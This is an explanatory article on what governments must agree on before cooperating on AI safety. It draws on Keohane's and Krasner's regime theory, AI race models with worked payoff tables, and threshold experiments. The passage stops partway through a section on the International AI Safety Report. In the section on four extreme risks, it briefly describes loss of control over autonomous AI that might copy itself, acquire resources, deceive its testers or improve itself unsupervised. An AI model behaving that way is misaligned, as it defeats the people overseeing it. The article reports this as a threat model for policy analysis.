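# What states must agree on before they can cooperate on AI: stakes, desired futures, principles and deployment norms

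## What does it mean to agree on the stakes, on a desired future or on a norm?

International AI governance is the work governments do together to manage the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). It includes summit declarations, talks between pairs of governments, joint testing of AI systems and proposals for treaties. Much of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the governments at the first AI safety summit called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason, that a system developed in one country can do harm in another, so even rivals may have to manage the danger together.

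These governments disagree about how dangerous AI is and what a good outcome would look like. One view is that they must settle these disagreements before they can cooperate seriously. Another is that they can start cooperating before they do, or that the disagreements don't matter for cooperation. The dispute is hard to follow, and its claims are harder to test, as long as "agreement" can mean a shared forecast, a shared hope or a shared rule.

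### Four things two governments could agree on

The American and Chinese governments are some way from deciding whether each will require safety tests before a company releases a powerful new model. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the US government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Companies may decline the resulting tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Exchanging methods is much less than a mutual duty to test,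 but it is easy to see what the two governments would have to discuss if they considered such a duty.

The two sides would have to discuss facts and probabilities. How likely is it that an untested model would let an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid? Would a month of testing catch the problem? These questions have right answers, even if nobody knows them yet, and evidence can in principle bring the two sides closer.

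Governments with identical forecasts may still value the same outcome differently, and one may even see a gain where another sees a loss. In June 2026, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Beijing would not see that as a loss, however much data the two governments shared. The stakes therefore include both what each party stands to gain or lose from AI and how likely it thinks each outcome is.

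A desired future is the state of the world that a party wants AI to help bring about, including who holds power in it. Two governments could both want to prevent AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and still want quite different futures. One might want its own companies to lead permanently, while the other might want no country to have a permanent lead.

A deployment norm is an expectation that governments and companies share about when and how an AI system may be released or used, whether or not any law requires it. It might cover which models need a test, who runs it and what result stops a release. A shared principle is a looser, general standard that the parties endorse without fixing how it applies. For example, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed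 out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Without that detail, it is hard to say which weapon or procedure would breach the principle.

Two governments can agree on a testing rule while disagreeing about both the probability of the harm and the damage it would do. Suppose government A puts the chance that an untested model causes a major cyberattack at 10 percent, and the damage at 100 in some common unit. Government B puts the chance at 1 percent and the damage at 1,000. Both expect a loss of 10. If testing would halve that loss, each government gains 5 from a test, so both will accept one that costs 3.

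Suppose instead that both governments assign the attack the same 10 percent probability and the same loss of 100, but B also believes that a month's delay would give its rival a lead, which B values as a loss of 8. B will refuse the test, although it agrees with A about the attack. How often either case arises among real governments is an empirical question.

### Cooperation is not harmony

The American political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) argued in *After Hegemony* that cooperation between governments is different from a match between their interests, so clashing interests do not by themselves rule out cooperation. The book is about how states can cooperate in the world economy when no single power dominates it.

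Keohane uses "harmony" to describe a situation in which the policies each government would pursue in its own interest, ignoring everyone else's, happen to help the others reach their goals. The standard example is the idealized market of the classical economists, in which traders benefit everyone by pursuing their own interests. Harmony requires no diplomacy, so governments would have nothing to negotiate if each already tested every frontier model thoroughly, for its own reasons and to its neighbors' satisfaction.

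Where harmony is absent, the outcome depends on whether governments try to adjust their policies to one another's objectives. If they don't try, the result is discord, in which each government sees the others' policies as obstacles and blames them for it. Governments cooperate, on Keohane's definition, when mutual adjustment leads each to regard the policies its partners actually follow as helping it toward its own objectives. Cooperation therefore presupposes actual or potential conflict. The adjustment may come through threats as well as promises, one side may defer to the other, and the benefits need not be equal.

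Even close allies need to adjust their policies to cooperate. The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models before release, but had reversed that request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In Keohane's terms, the request produced discord because it hindered a British goal, and the reversal made cooperation possible again. The report does not establish why the administration reversed the request, so it is not evidence that the two governments had come to agree about the dangers.

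Keohane also warned that a failure to cooperate does not by itself prove that the parties' interests were incompatible, though an observer can always claim that they were. Romeo and Juliet had the same interest, to marry each other, but their plan failed because a letter was not delivered.

Cooperation covers any arrangement in which states adjust their conduct to one another for mutual benefit, from parallel policies to joint institutions. Coordination is a looser form, in which states pursue an agreed aim in parallel, each by its own means. This definition follows Bucknall and colleagues, who contrast coordination with collaboration, where the parties carry out a task jointly. They class the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 as coordination. In it, 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI toward good uses. Their example of collaboration is joint testing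 by the American and British AI safety institutes.

Keohane's test is stricter in requiring governments to adjust their behavior, so a statement of shared intent that leaves every government doing what it would have done anyway would not count as cooperation.

Bucknall and colleagues concede that the vocabulary is not settled. The term "coordination" causes the most confusion. Keohane uses "policy coordination" for the whole process of mutual adjustment. Game theorists use "coordination" more narrowly, for a situation in which each party does best by matching what the others do, and the difficulty is to settle on one of several workable options. The textbook case is drivers choosing which side of the road to use. Once everyone keeps to the left, nobody gains by switching, so the arrangement needs little policing. A ban on releasing untested models could be a different problem, because a company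 or country might gain by cheating while the rest comply.

### Regimes, soft law and binding law

Much of what governments agree on lasts longer than a single deal but is less formal than an organization. Scholars of international relations call such arrangements regimes. The standard definition comes from *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (Krasner, 1982), which describes a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, around which "actors' expectations converge" in some area of international affairs. The table illustrates these four parts with Keohane's account of the monetary regime after the Second World War and with an imaginary regime for testing AI models.

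| Part of a regime | Krasner's meaning | Postwar monetary regime | Imaginary testing regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beliefs about facts, causes and what is right | Open trade and payments are valuable | Untested frontier models can do grave harm across borders |
| Norms | General rights and obligations | States should not manipulate exchange rates for national advantage | Governments should not allow the release of untested frontier models |
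| Rules | Specific instructions and prohibitions | Pegged exchange rates, 1958 to 1971 | Thirty days of hacking tests before any release |
| Decision-making procedures | Practices for making and carrying out joint choices | Consultation when a rate was to change | A yearly meeting of testing bodies to revise the tests |

Krasner treated principles and norms as the defining features of a regime, since different sets of rules can serve the same principles. After 1973 governments let exchange rates float, which ended the old rules, but they still accepted the norm against manipulating rates. Keohane accepted that rules change more easily than principles, but doubted that norms and rules can be sharply separated, because a broad rule is hard to distinguish from a specific norm.

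Krasner's scheme divides the subject differently from the four objects of agreement. His "principles" include beliefs about facts and about what is right, and Keohane adds that they generally define the purposes members are expected to pursue. Forecasts, valuations and a desired future can therefore all fall under one of his headings, while the other three cover conduct. That one heading is too broad here, because much of the debate is about which of those beliefs states must agree on first, if any. Diplomats also use the word "principle" differently. When they speak of a "principle" of human oversight, they mean a general standard of behavior, which Krasner would call a norm.

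Krasner also distinguished regimes from agreements, which may be one-off bargains. He cited the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that the restraints both sides observed in the Korean War were not a regime because they rested on short-term calculation and would change when the calculation did. A regime involves some willingness to give up an immediate advantage in the expectation that others will do so later.

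Commitments also differ in whether they are legally binding. A state that breaks a treaty in force to which it is a party violates international law, even if no court or police force can make it comply. Soft law consists of written commitments, such as declarations and codes of conduct, that create no such legal duty. The Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement are soft law, so a government that ignores them may face political consequences but breaks no legal obligation.

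A binding treaty can be very vague, and a voluntary commitment can be precise enough to set a deadline. For example, the Trump administration has a nonbinding accord with frontier AI companies, and in December 2026 the two sides set deadlines for four of its goals, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside safety auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Anyone can check in January whether the companies have hired them. The accord is not international soft law, since only one government is party to it, but declarations between states can be just as specific.

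### Necessary conditions and helpful ones

The claim that governments "must" agree on the stakes before they cooperate has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that cooperation never happens without prior agreement. The weak version is that cooperation is possible without prior agreement but more likely with it. One clear case of states cooperating without prior agreement would refute the strong version, but testing the weak version requires comparing many cases, which is difficult in a field as young as AI diplomacy. Neither version implies that agreement is sufficient for cooperation.

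Whether a condition is necessary also depends on the kind of cooperation. Two governments may need very little common ground to set up a telephone line and much more to admit each other's inspectors to a data center. Keohane argued that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, so a condition that is necessary at the start may stop being necessary later.

States can also reach agreement through talks rather than before them. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). They settled on a procedure and left much of the substance for later. They also did not wait until they trusted each other. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described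 the plan as taking shape amid fierce rivalry and accusations of AI theft. However, an alert channel requires little of either side, and the same sequence may not work for agreements that demand more.

If in a few years the two governments hold similar views of the danger and cooperate closely, the talks may have produced the shared view. An observer might instead conclude that the shared view made the cooperation possible. Keohane's theory allows for talks to have this effect. He called self-interest "elastic and largely subjective", since it depends on what a government expects to follow from its actions and on what it values. He thought regimes could change those expectations, and perhaps the values too. To tell cause from effect, one has to know what each side believed before the talks began.

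### Four answers

Krasner listed five causes scholars had used to explain why regimes develop: self-interest, political power, diffuse norms and principles, usage and custom, and knowledge. The four main answers to the question of what states must agree on before they can cooperate on AI draw roughly on different parts of that list.

According to the stakes-first answer, governments will not accept burdensome limits on AI until they broadly agree on how likely the dangers are and how bad they would be.

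According to the shared-vision-first answer, governments must agree on the future they want, including who gets the power and the benefits, as well as on the dangers. *Global Governance of AI*, by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, makes a version of this argument when it says that many countries without frontier AI are likely to make their participation depend on how the benefits are distributed.

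The practice-first answer is based on usage and custom. On this view, governments should begin with limited joint work, such as alert channels and common tests, and either let wider agreement grow out of it or do without that agreement. Philosophers have described how people can share principles or practices while differing over the reasons for them.

According to the power-and-verification-first answer, whether states cooperate depends on the balance of power, including each side's fear that its rival will gain more, and on the ability to check that others comply. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that Bessent made the argument about power in May 2026, when he attributed Beijing's interest in discussing guardrails to America's lead in AI. The Future of Life Institute makes the argument about verification, warning that states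 may be reluctant to join an agreement without reliable information on compliance.

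## When does cooperation depend on what each side believes is at stake?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help check the logic of the stakes-first answer. The method is to change a government's belief about the danger, hold everything else fixed and see whether its best choice changes. In simple models, the best choice changes only when the belief crosses a threshold. Two governments past that threshold can therefore disagree considerably about the danger without preventing cooperation, and governments may still race even if they agree exactly.

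### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of why cooperation fails. It began in the 1950s at RAND, an American research organization, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, two arrested partners in crime can each stay silent (cooperate) or betray the other for a lighter sentence (defect). Trust doesn't help if they play only once, because a prisoner who is certain the other will stay silent still gains by talking.

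In an assurance game, each side wants to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. In the traditional example, the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other may chase hares to avoid going home with nothing. The game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both hunt the stag, and in the other, both chase hares.

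People who see no way to stop an AI race often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. They argue that if one country holds back, another will build the technology anyway, which would be worse. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes this argument and disputes it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is instead a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game, because the race would itself raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the systems. Whether governments would see it that way depends on how large they think those risks are.

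### A worked example

The following game is an original illustration. Its payoffs are arbitrary, and it is not taken from any of the published models discussed below.

Two states, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to race or show restraint. If both show restraint, each gets 60. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 50. If either or both race, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and leaves both with 0, so the expected payoffs in those cases are the figures above multiplied by 1 − p.

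| Probability of catastrophe (p) | Race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Left behind | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 20 | No level is enough |
| 0.2 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 16 | No level is enough |
| 0.4 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 60 | 15 | 6 | 0.23 |

Suppose states A and B agree that the race has a one in five chance of ending in catastrophe (p = 0.2). If B restrains, A gets 80 by racing and 60 by restraining. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and 16 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race even though they agree exactly on the risk.

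Racing alone is worth 100(1 − p), which is less than the 60 from mutual restraint once p is above 0.4. Above that threshold, a state does best to restrain if it expects the other to restrain. It still does best to race if it expects the other to race, because 50(1 − p) is more than 20(1 − p) for any p below 1. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each state's choice depends on how confident it is that the other will restrain.

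Let q be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint gives A an expected 60q + 20(1 − p)(1 − q), while racing gives 100(1 − p)q + 50(1 − p)(1 − q). For p above 0.4, restraint is at least as good when q is at least 30(1 − p)/(70p − 10). This threshold is 0.6 at p = 0.5 and 0.23 at p = 0.7. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make up for a lack of trust, but only when p is above 0.4.

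The kind of agreement states need depends on whether they want to achieve a shared goal or avoid a shared danger. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, described two kinds of dilemma that lead self-interested states to prefer joint decisions to independent ones. In dilemmas of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, states acting alone miss an outcome they would all prefer, so they need formal arrangements that can catch cheats and secure compliance. In dilemmas of common aversions, states all want to avoid some outcome, such as a collision, and have to agree on how to do so. This requires only a self-enforcing convention, like the rule about which side of the road to use.

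Everyone would want to avoid an AI catastrophe, but an agreement to restrain can enforce itself only if this common fear outweighs the prize. At p = 0.2, each state would break its promise to restrain even if it trusted the other completely, so they would need monitoring and penalties.

### When the two sides hold different beliefs

Now suppose that A puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.2. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, its best reply is to race too, although A would have held back if B had also put the probability at 0.5.

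If A puts the danger at 0.5 and B puts it at 0.7, restraint can hold, provided A is at least 60 percent confident that B will show restraint and B is at least 23 percent confident that A will. Their estimates are still far apart, but the gap does no harm because both are above the 0.4 threshold. Each state needs to think the danger exceeds its own threshold, but the two don't need to share a forecast.

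Each state's line also depends on what it values, so agreement on probabilities is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation in this game. If B thought that leading the world alone was worth 150 instead of 100, racing alone at p = 0.5 would be worth 75 to it, and it would race even though it shared A's forecast. If B instead counted a catastrophe as −100, its line would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, and it would prefer restraint with a trusted partner even if it put the danger at only 0.3.

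So far A has known what B believes. Suppose instead that both states privately put the danger at 0.7, but each thinks the other puts it at 0.2. Each expects the other to race, so both race, even though they agree about the danger. Telling A what B believes may not be enough, because if A thinks B still expects A to race, A should expect B to race too. To remove such doubts, the states need common knowledge of their views, meaning that both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. Even then, a mutual race remains an equilibrium, so each state also needs some assurance about what the other will do.

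*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies the same reasoning to AI companies that might cut back on safety to get ahead of competitors. It argues that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, perhaps especially between countries with different languages and cultures. It also argues that if a less cautious company sees little downside to cutting back on safety, more cautious companies become less confident that others will match their restraint, and so have less reason to show it.

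### Five ways to make restraint easier

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, identified five factors that help cooperation. One is high trust, meaning confidence that the other side will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs: a larger shared gain if both sides cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating when the other side defects, a smaller gain from exploiting the other side's cooperation, and a larger shared loss if everyone defects. The table applies these four to the worked example at p = 0.5, changing one number at a time.

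| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original payoffs | 0.60 |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint worth 70, up from 60 | 0.43 |
| Low exposure | Being left behind worth 40, up from 20 | 0.33 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone worth 80, down from 100 | 0.43 |
| Shared downside | Mutual race worth 50 falls to 40 | 0.50 |

Closer desired futures can substitute for trust, because how bad it is to be left behind depends on what the winner would do with its power. A state that expects its rival to dominate it might value that outcome at 20. If the two states' desired futures were closer, so that the loser kept its independence and some of the benefits, the value might be 40. At p = 0.5, a state that wrongly trusted its rival would then lose 5 instead of 15, and the confidence required to cooperate would fall from 0.6 to 0.33.

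The effect is this large only if the value of a mutual race stays at 50. But a mutual race also has a loser, so a milder defeat would raise that value too. Suppose the 50 stands for an even chance of 100 or 20, minus 10 for losses from the contest itself. Raising the loser's share to 40 makes a mutual race worth 60, and the confidence required falls only to 0.5. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges a related problem in its own race model, which treats defeat by a rival and catastrophe as equally bad. States would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and allowing for that could make defection more tempting, particularly when the perceived risk of catastrophe is low.

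Making defeat milder is also not enough to stop a race if states think the danger is small. At p = 0.2, racing still dominates when being left behind is worth 40. Reducing the winner's prize does more, because it lowers the threshold for p. If racing alone were worth 80, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. States could try to change such payoffs by treaty. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact, sometimes self-enforcing, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

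Trust and incentives also affect each other. Askell and colleagues point out that when one side has more to gain from cooperating, the other has more reason to trust it. This can start a virtuous cycle, while a visible loss of trust can start a vicious one.

### One racer as dangerous as two

The most important assumption in the example is that one racer creates as much danger as two. This is plausible if the danger comes from the first system to cross some level of capability, whoever builds it, but less plausible if each project carries its own risk of an accident or if competition makes both sides careless.

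Suppose a lone racer runs half the risk of a two-way race. If a two-way race has a 0.5 chance of catastrophe, a lone racer faces a 0.25 chance and expects a payoff of 75, so racing dominates again. Racing alone stops being attractive only when the two-way risk exceeds 0.8. But joining a race now adds to the danger. At a two-way risk of 0.9, a state facing a racer gets 11 by staying out and 5 by joining in, so restraint is better whatever the other side does. Restraint never dominates in the original example, because joining a race that has already started adds no risk.

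*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues similarly that a catastrophe that harms everyone enters both players' payoffs in the same way, so it cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. In a simple version from the worked example, if A is certain that B will race, A compares 50(1 − p) with 20(1 − p), so p does not affect A's choice. Tan reaches the pessimistic conclusion that a larger catastrophe would not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people can. It would only widen the range of conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

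This conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will accelerate regardless and that the runner-up will get almost nothing. Tan contrasts it with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that safe development can be a stable outcome when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. In the report's model, the players decide before the race begins, when each can still hope to influence the other. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the rival is already racing, and much less about how bad a catastrophe would be.

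Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed along the way. The danger depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is intermediate, both racing and "pacing", or keeping in step with safety research, are equilibria, as in an assurance game. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader's own system sets the level of danger and the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

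*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, where a winner that has raced faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For equally capable states, with little technological uncertainty and a winner who takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that a state will pause if its rival pauses once the harm from losing control of AI exceeds about 1.6 times the value of winning safely. It will pause against a racing rival only when the harm reaches about 8.9 times that value. Cutting the winner's advantage by 30 percent lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

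None of these numbers is an estimate for the real world. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More importantly for the stakes-first answer, losing control is equally bad for both states in the model. Roussel and colleagues expect differing beliefs to matter but leave them to future work.

### Is it safer to know how far a rival has got?

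Knowing what a rival thinks of the danger is different from knowing how close the rival is to winning. Many race models are about the rival's progress, and in some of them knowing more about that progress makes matters worse.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much each team minds a rival's success, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

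For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the model's formulas give a 25 percent risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 50 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 52 percent if each knows both. A leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. If enmity falls to 0.5, the three risks fall to 0, 33 and 30 percent. Enmity is the model's closest equivalent to a gap between desired futures, and reducing it always reduces the risk.

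In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) made this model more realistic by adding luck, so that the stronger state doesn't always win. They found that open information about both sides' capabilities is usually safer than secrecy, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory and a close contest leads both sides to slash safety.

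Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States quickly built up its own arsenal in response. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows that false beliefs about a rival can drive a race, but it doesn't test the model, because the researchers chose their cases to illustrate it.

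Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined states that differ in how much they mind a disaster. The expected safety of the race rises, or at least does not fall, as states mind disaster more on average. But a state that minds disaster a lot will still lower its own safety in response to a rival that neglects safety. This is a gradual version of the worked example, where one unworried state pulls the other into the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies will be more careful, but they assume this in the model and did not test it.

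In the extended model, each state invests less in safety when the loser's tests add to the danger as well as the winner's, because the other side's carelessness can undo its efforts.

Fudenberg and Koh give a clearer reason to want openness. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing therefore lasts only if that delay is short enough. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, so they can use information only to judge whether cutting corners is worthwhile. Firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to respond to a rival's cheating. Governments are closer to this second case because they can respond to what they see.

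### What laboratory games show about uncertainty

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people behave as such models predict. They wanted to know which kind of uncertainty about a catastrophe undermines cooperation. They split 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten, and ten groups played each of four versions of a game.

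Each student received €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, regardless of who bought it. In the basic version, each member lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips in total. The students first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, both non-binding, and then made their real choices. Other versions left the loss uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain values at the end.

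| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no detectable harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. This is because a single chip can decide whether the loss occurs when the threshold is known. If nine others buy 15 chips each, a player who buys none saves €5.25, after subtracting the lost payments, but brings on a loss of €15. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, his paper on the underlying theory, that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range cuts the chance of the loss by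 only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, but an expensive chip costs €0.95 after the €0.05 payment. The purchase would benefit the group but not the buyer, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

Whether the students kept their promises also depended on whether they knew the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When it was uncertain, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged, as did 75 percent when the loss was uncertain too. Players who knew the threshold trusted each other more because they could see that the others had good reason to keep their word, which supports the claim by Askell and colleagues that trust depends on incentives.

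By this arithmetic, cooperation should fail once uncertainty passes a particular level. If the possible thresholds span w chips, an extra chip saves its buyer €15/w, so it is worth €0.95 only when w is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten were certain to avoid the loss and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group failed. The share of students who kept their pledges fell from 98 percent with a known threshold to 80 percent with the first of these ranges, 55 percent with the second and 18 percent with the widest range tested.

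The results for the known threshold and for the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, so the later paper probably reuses those sessions rather than replicating them. But other researchers have found the same pattern. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites several experiments in which coordination collapses when the threshold is uncertain, though people still contribute more than when there is no threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some studies find it helps to know the odds of each possible threshold, while others find no significant effect.

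### From students to states

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the students that the game was about the climate, and they argue that the results apply wherever people must act together to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. They note that climate negotiators have also agreed on a collective goal and then pledged too little to meet it. That fits the experiment but doesn't show that uncertainty about the threshold caused the low pledges.

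The comparison between versions of the game is the most useful part of the evidence. Similar students behaved very differently when one feature of the game changed, so that feature, rather than their character, probably explains the difference. We can learn much less about governments from the success rates. The students were equal and anonymous, played the real game once, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. They also had a €20 reserve so that nobody would lose money by taking part. Governments differ in power, deal with each other for decades, can reward or penalize one another, and answer to voters or factions at home. Some of these differences would make cooperation easier than in the laboratory, and others would make it harder.

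A bigger difference from AI is that no student could win anything by getting ahead of the others. The games test whether people will contribute their share to prevent a common loss, and they have no equivalent of the 100 points for racing alone. A government that hopes to dominate its rivals might defect even if it knew exactly where the danger began, so the results are more likely to overstate than understate how much a known threshold would help in an AI race. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the 150 chips, such as a level of capability beyond which a system is known to be uncontrollable.

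The experiments also tested uncertainty about the stakes rather than disagreement over them. Every player knew the same range of possible losses, and even the smallest, €10, was well above the €5.25 that a player could save by contributing nothing. A player convinced that the loss would be only €5 would have done better to keep the money. In a group aiming for exactly 150 chips, one such player could make the group miss its target. Each of the two failures in the basic version happened because one student bought far fewer chips than promised.

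## Do governments and experts agree today on what AI puts at stake?

In the worked example, restraint was possible only when each state put the chance of catastrophe above its own threshold. Nobody can check this directly for real governments, because they publish lists of risks but rarely say how probable they think each one is. The indirect evidence comes from laws and policy papers, assessments by scientists whom governments nominated, and surveys of experts. It suggests that governments and experts widely agree on which risks belong on the list, but agree much less on how likely or urgent those risks are.

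### Four risks in eight jurisdictions

The boldest claim of agreement comes from *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a study by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group. It examines laws and policies in the European Union (EU) and seven countries: Brazil, China, India, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, the study found that these jurisdictions are taking increasingly complementary approaches to four extreme risks.

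One risk is large-scale cyberattacks run by AI. Waslekar's team worry especially about AI in the early-warning and decision-support systems of nuclear forces, where having less time to decide could lead to a catastrophic mistake. Another risk is that AI could help people with biological and chemical weapons. According to ICT4Peace's summary of the evidence, non-experts using advanced models can already write laboratory protocols of nearly expert quality. Other risks include mass manipulation of opinion and irreversible loss of human control over highly autonomous systems, which might copy themselves, acquire resources, deceive their testers or improve themselves unsupervised.

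The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to assess the same four risks.

But similar documents are weak evidence of similar beliefs. A government might require safety tests because it fears a man-made pandemic, because its companies want to sell in Europe, or because it wants to know what those companies have built. In the first example of a testing rule, the two governments accepted the same test although their estimates of the danger differed tenfold.

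The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which co-hosted the study's launch, republished a commentary that sets out the case, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Some of the documents it cites are not government policy. Its Emirati evidence is a framework from a company, G42, and part of its Chinese evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, an AI safety organization. The American evidence includes a draft bill, state laws and the June executive order, which is mainly about cybersecurity. None of this establishes what the leaders in Washington or Beijing think about losing control of AI. The commentary also introduces all four risks as undisputed but then calls loss of control the most debated.

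Waslekar's team want developers to show that dangerous processes in their systems would die out faster than they spread. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) quotes them as saying that their framework's goal is "not to estimate the true probability of catastrophe", and they do not claim to have measured beliefs about that probability. They also concede that countries perceive the risk differently depending on how far they have developed or commercialized AI, which is one reason some avoid discussing extreme risks.

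Strategic Foresight Group also has an interest in finding agreement. According to its report *Existential Risks* (2026), the group and the Future of Life Institute have jointly steered a process since January 2025 to develop convergence on these risks. The finding could still be right, but a team looking for differences would probably have found plenty in the same countries.

### What the scientists agreed on

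Scientists have gone further than governments toward a common account of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), mandated by the Bletchley summit, reviews the research on general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations, including China, India, the EU and the United Kingdom, nominated members of its advisory panel. The United States is not among them. It backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, as the report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed.

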